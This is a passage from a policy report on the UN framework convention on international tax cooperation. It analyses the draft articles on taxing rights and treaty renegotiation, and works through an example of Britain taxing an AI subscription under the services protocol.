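Norway wants to move the principles into the preamble because it finds their legal meaning hard to establish. India replies that they are needed as "interpretative anchors" for the other articles. The African Group, which represents 54 countries, also wants to keep them as drafted, according to Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026). Moving them would weaken them less than this dispute suggests, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context for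 interpreting a treaty.

Brazil has asked for the article on sustainable development to go further and say that tax cooperation must respect, protect and promote all human rights and help to reduce inequalities, including those of gender and race. Mexico supported Brazil, but the African Group preferred to leave the article unchanged, and India would accept only additions that did not prescribe policy. So the governments that most want to tax foreign companies do not always ask for stronger human rights language. They can argue for the revenue on grounds of fairness between states, and some may not want a clause that could lead others to examine how they spend it.

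Comments published by ISODEC, a Ghanaian campaign group, also call for "significant strengthening" of the convention's principles once governments have settled the commitments.

Even a stronger principle would not give patients or pupils a way to bring a complaint. Under article 22 of the July draft, a state could take a dispute about the convention to conciliation if negotiations failed. Conciliators normally propose a settlement that either side may reject. If Kenya and Luxembourg both joined, Kenya would still gain a procedure to use against Luxembourg that it lacks under the Covenant's complaints system. The disputes protocol would let a company that thought two countries had taxed it wrongly ask their tax authorities to resolve the matter, but it would give no such route to a mother in Nairobi who blamed a tax ruling for the lack of a local school.

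### From a right to tax to a fair allocation

One delegate called the article on dividing taxing rights the heart of the convention. Its wording became weaker between October 2025 and July 2026. The UN's *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2025) gave every jurisdiction where a taxpayer does business, including those where "markets are located", a right to tax the resulting income. By January, the *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026) limited this to a right to tax "a portion" of that income.

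Article 5 of the July draft does not expressly give any country a right to tax. A fair allocation of taxing rights must "reflect the real economic contribution" of each country, including those where a company creates value, has its market, earns revenue or finds its users or data. The company need not be physically present. But states only have to "explore and pursue cooperative approaches" to reach a fair allocation. Negotiators had also removed from this article an earlier requirement to renegotiate inconsistent tax treaties, and Zambia and the African Group complained that the remaining text was no longer a commitment.

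In the call-centre example, the word "and" in that list could affect whether Britain can tax income from the £4 million AI subscription. Britain has the market and the users, but California could claim that it created the value. India fears that a country would have to meet every condition on the list before it could tax, and wants to replace "and" with "or", which would let Britain qualify easily. Sweden and Switzerland would rather copy an existing UN formula, under which companies pay tax where economic activity occurs and value is created. An AI company could use that wording to argue that nearly all of its profit was taxable in its home country. Kenya objected that this approach had caused the unfairness in the first place.

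Other governments worry that several countries would tax the same income. Denmark, Norway, Singapore and China raised this in August. Brazil answers that later protocols can decide how much weight each factor gets.

Britain accepts that there is a case for giving customers' countries more rights over the profits of the largest and most profitable multinationals, but it opposes giving those countries a general right to tax. Its position is understandable, even though it is the host state in the call-centre example, because Britain exports many services and a general right would let other countries tax British firms too.

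Taxing multinationals where their real economic activity takes place could raise large sums if states fully adopted the approach. Tax Justice Network's page of live updates on the Nairobi talks, *UN tax convention* (2025), includes the group's earlier estimate that this would raise an extra $500 billion a year without any increase in tax rates. But under the July text, states are only asked to explore such an approach, so the estimate does not show what they would gain by ratifying the convention.

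### Could Britain tax the subscription?

The services protocol is more specific than article 5. Suppose Britain buys the subscription from Anthropic's Irish company, which contracts with its British business customers. Suppose too that Britain and Ireland both join the protocol and agree that it replaces the rules in their existing tax treaty.

The subscription would probably count as an automated digital service, which the July draft defines as a service provided over the internet or another electronic network with minimal human involvement. The draft's list of examples includes cloud computing but not AI. The African Group wants to add AI services to the list and change the definition to "no or minimal" involvement, so that it clearly covers systems that work on their own. These changes would remove doubt, but the protocol would cover AI services even without them, because the list is open-ended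 and there is another category for general service fees.

Britain would also have the necessary connection to the income. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, an analysis by ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, explains that a country could tax a digital service if the payment came from there or if the consumer or end users were there. The British firm pays the fee and its customers make the calls, so the seller could owe tax in Britain even without an office, or permanent establishment, there.

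The amount is much less certain. The draft lets the source country tax the whole fee up to a maximum rate, which negotiators have left blank. The supplier may choose to pay tax on its profit instead, based on a "reasonable allocation" that takes account of its sales in the country. The next table shows what Britain might collect on the £4 million fee, with its 25 per cent corporate rate applied to profit.

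| Basis of the tax | Taxable amount | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fee, at 3 per cent | £4 million | £120,000 |
| The whole fee, at 10 per cent | £4 million | £400,000 |
| Profit, divided in proportion to sales | £1 million | £250,000 |
| Profit, under the formula in the UN's model treaty | £300,000 | £75,000 |
| Profit, if the seller keeps only £20,000 of it | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| Profit, if the supplier makes a loss | None | None |

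The formula in the UN's model treaty lets the customer's country tax 30 per cent of the profit on local sales. A supplier would choose whichever basis cost it least, so a loss-making AI company could pay nothing, whatever maximum rate governments agreed on. The £5,000 case is also realistic. ICTD points out that the draft counts only the profit of the company providing the service, not that of the rest of its group. If the Irish seller paid most of its income to its American parent, it would have little profit for Britain to tax.

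South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental research organisation for developing countries, wants the protocol to specify how to treat losses and to stop companies from artificially reducing their taxable profit. Tax Justice Network asks for more work on dividing profits by formula in its *submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026). Some opponents also think the current wording is poor. France and Switzerland called it unworkable, and Kenya expects multinationals to argue that profits "reasonably" belong wherever they keep their intellectual property.

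European governments, Japan and the United Arab Emirates object instead that taxing whole fees ignores costs and could overtax companies. The African Group replies that withholding part of each payment is the only method many of its members can realistically enforce. Kenya's difficulty in collecting tax from foreign digital companies supports this. The two sides may be closer than they appear because, as Nigeria pointed out, the draft already lets a country tax profits instead of fees under its own law.

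The protocol could also make customers less likely to end up paying the tax, because the home state would have to give the supplier credit for it. If the home state taxed the £1 million profit at 15 per cent, the credit would normally be limited to £150,000. That would cover a British tax of £120,000 but leave £250,000 of a £400,000 tax uncovered. A low British rate would therefore give the supplier little reason to raise its price, although Anthropic's present terms would still require the customer to pay the tax.

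The Philippines would gain much less. When software in Britain replaces an agent in Manila, neither the payer nor the consumer is in the Philippines. Its best hope is the rule that lets a country tax a digital service if "user data" comes from there. The draft does not define that term. If an AI company trained its software on recordings of the agents' calls, the Philippines could try to claim that this data came from Manila. But the agents were not users of the AI service, and the callers were in Britain. Many governments also want only one source country for each payment, and Britain would have the stronger claim to be that country.

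### Old treaties and the duty to renegotiate

These calculations assume that the protocol overrides the treaty between Britain and Ireland. Whether it should override existing tax treaties is the most disputed point in the negotiations. Such treaties cover 81 per cent of the world's imports of services by value, according to ICTD, so a protocol that applied only between countries without a treaty would not change how most of this trade is taxed.

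For low-income countries the share is only 11 per cent, so the protocol could affect far more of their trade, but not always to their benefit. Where no treaty exists, a country can already tax foreign suppliers at any rate it chooses. The protocol would cap that rate, and the draft applies the cap to digital services taxes too. A low-income country would have to weigh a lower rate against the benefit of having suppliers' home states credit its tax.

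Under article 21 of the July draft, the convention does not affect rights under earlier agreements, but states must take "progressive and meaningful steps" to bring their tax agreements into line with it. If one party asks another to renegotiate, the other must start negotiating in good faith and without undue delay. Every party must also report how many such requests it has made and received, and what happened to them.

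This would go further than the Committee's advice that states should negotiate in good faith on the convention itself. At present, a host state that says a tax treaty stops it from raising money for health care can also say that the other government has no clear duty even to discuss changing the treaty. Article 21 would make that excuse much weaker, and the reports would show whether the host state had ever asked for a change. The article might therefore do more to strengthen people's claims against their own government than against a home state.

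Even so, Brazil describes article 21 as an obligation to make best efforts, not to guarantee a result. The African Group wants a stronger article that requires parties to bring their treaties into line even if nobody asks, by deadlines set by the conference of the parties. The South Centre would prefer the services protocol to override inconsistent treaties automatically. If governments reject this, the Centre suggests requiring them to renegotiate those treaties within a fixed time, using a single instrument that could amend many treaties at once.

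Countries including Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Japan and Singapore think the duties to renegotiate and report could undermine legal certainty and sovereignty. In Nairobi, Ireland said on behalf of all 27 EU states that obligations to modify existing commitments should apply only to states that explicitly agree to them, according to Tax Justice Network. A treaty already binds only the states that ratify it, so in practice the EU seems to be asking for a second consent. A home state could then join the convention without changing any tax treaty it wanted to keep. That would protect the terms Ireland has agreed with each of its treaty partners, but a host state's position would change little.

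The European concern about vague duties has more force. Germany said in August that the draft was unacceptable partly because it created binding obligations without explaining their legal content. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), from a Canadian think tank, says that the commitments must be strong enough to make states act, but that open-ended duties could make them reconsider signing. A government cannot easily tell its parliament what "progressive and meaningful steps" would require, for example.

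Tanzania warned of the opposite danger, that tax cooperation itself would become optional. Protocols are already optional, and some governments also want to make individual provisions optional and allow reservations, which would let a state join the convention without accepting certain articles. As a compromise, Switzerland suggested allowing reservations to some operational rules, such as those on administrative help, but not to the core commitments.

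### Tax rules that drain other countries' revenue

In Nairobi, India proposed a definition of harmful tax practices that would cover those that "distort cross-border taxation or erode the tax base of another jurisdiction". The proposal drew support from several regions. It resembles the Committee's 2025 statement that tax policies must not undermine other countries' capacity to raise revenue, but it would be part of a tax treaty and would not depend on anyone's interpretation of the Covenant.

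But the draft does not require states to end such practices or to avoid introducing new ones, so a government could agree that its secret tax rulings were harmful and keep issuing them. The draft only has states "explore" measures against such practices. The African Group wants states to "adopt" them, a change that Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed.

A host state also has to know about a ruling before it can object to it. Under the draft, tax offices would exchange information that is "foreseeably relevant". Italy and Japan defended this standard, but the African Group wants to remove it. A tax office that does not know a ruling exists may struggle to explain why it would be relevant. Without any standard, though, governments would worry about requests for large amounts of confidential data. Automatic exchange of rulings would avoid part of this problem because tax offices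 would not have to request them.

### If the United States stays out

If the British firm bought its subscription directly from California, the convention would not let Britain tax the profit, because Britain's treaty with the United States would remain in force. Britain might still have to request renegotiation, because the July draft's duty to align existing agreements is not limited to agreements with other parties. The United States could refuse, since the duty to answer such a request would bind only parties to the convention.

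This would also give AI companies a way around the services protocol. If Britain began taxing fees paid to Anthropic's Irish company, Anthropic could have its American company sign the contracts instead, as it already does for customers in most of the world. It would have to weigh the tax saved against its other reasons for using Ireland. Even if Anthropic kept using the Irish company, Britain could lose the revenue if tax authorities decided that this company was only passing the money on and the real recipient was American.

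Kenya, which has no tax treaty with the United States, can already tax American AI companies. The convention would not help it collect the money, because American tax authorities would have no duty to cooperate, and it would not stop the United States from threatening tariffs. A rule shared by a hundred countries might be harder to punish than one country's tax, because tariffs on all of them would cost American consumers far more. But the countries would all have to keep the rule under pressure, and several have already given up their digital services taxes one by one.

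The absence of the United States also makes the protocol less attractive to other home states. ICTD notes that many large exporters of services buy more services from the United States than they sell there. If the United States joined, these exporters could gain revenue from American suppliers in return for letting poorer countries tax the exporters' suppliers. Without it, they would be asked to make the same concession for much less in return.

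The convention could still reach AI companies based outside the United States. If France, China and Kenya all joined the services protocol, Kenya could tax subscriptions sold by Mistral or Alibaba, and France and China would have to give credit for the tax. That might disadvantage those companies against American rivals in countries whose treaties with the United States prevent a similar tax. France and China would then have a reason to insist on low rates. China already supports letting states choose which treaties the protocol changes.

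PwC warns that the United States' absence could limit the convention's effectiveness, but says the UN's work could still influence national laws and future treaty negotiations. That influence may take time, since Hebous and colleagues found no treaty in force that includes the UN model treaty's 2021 article on digital services.
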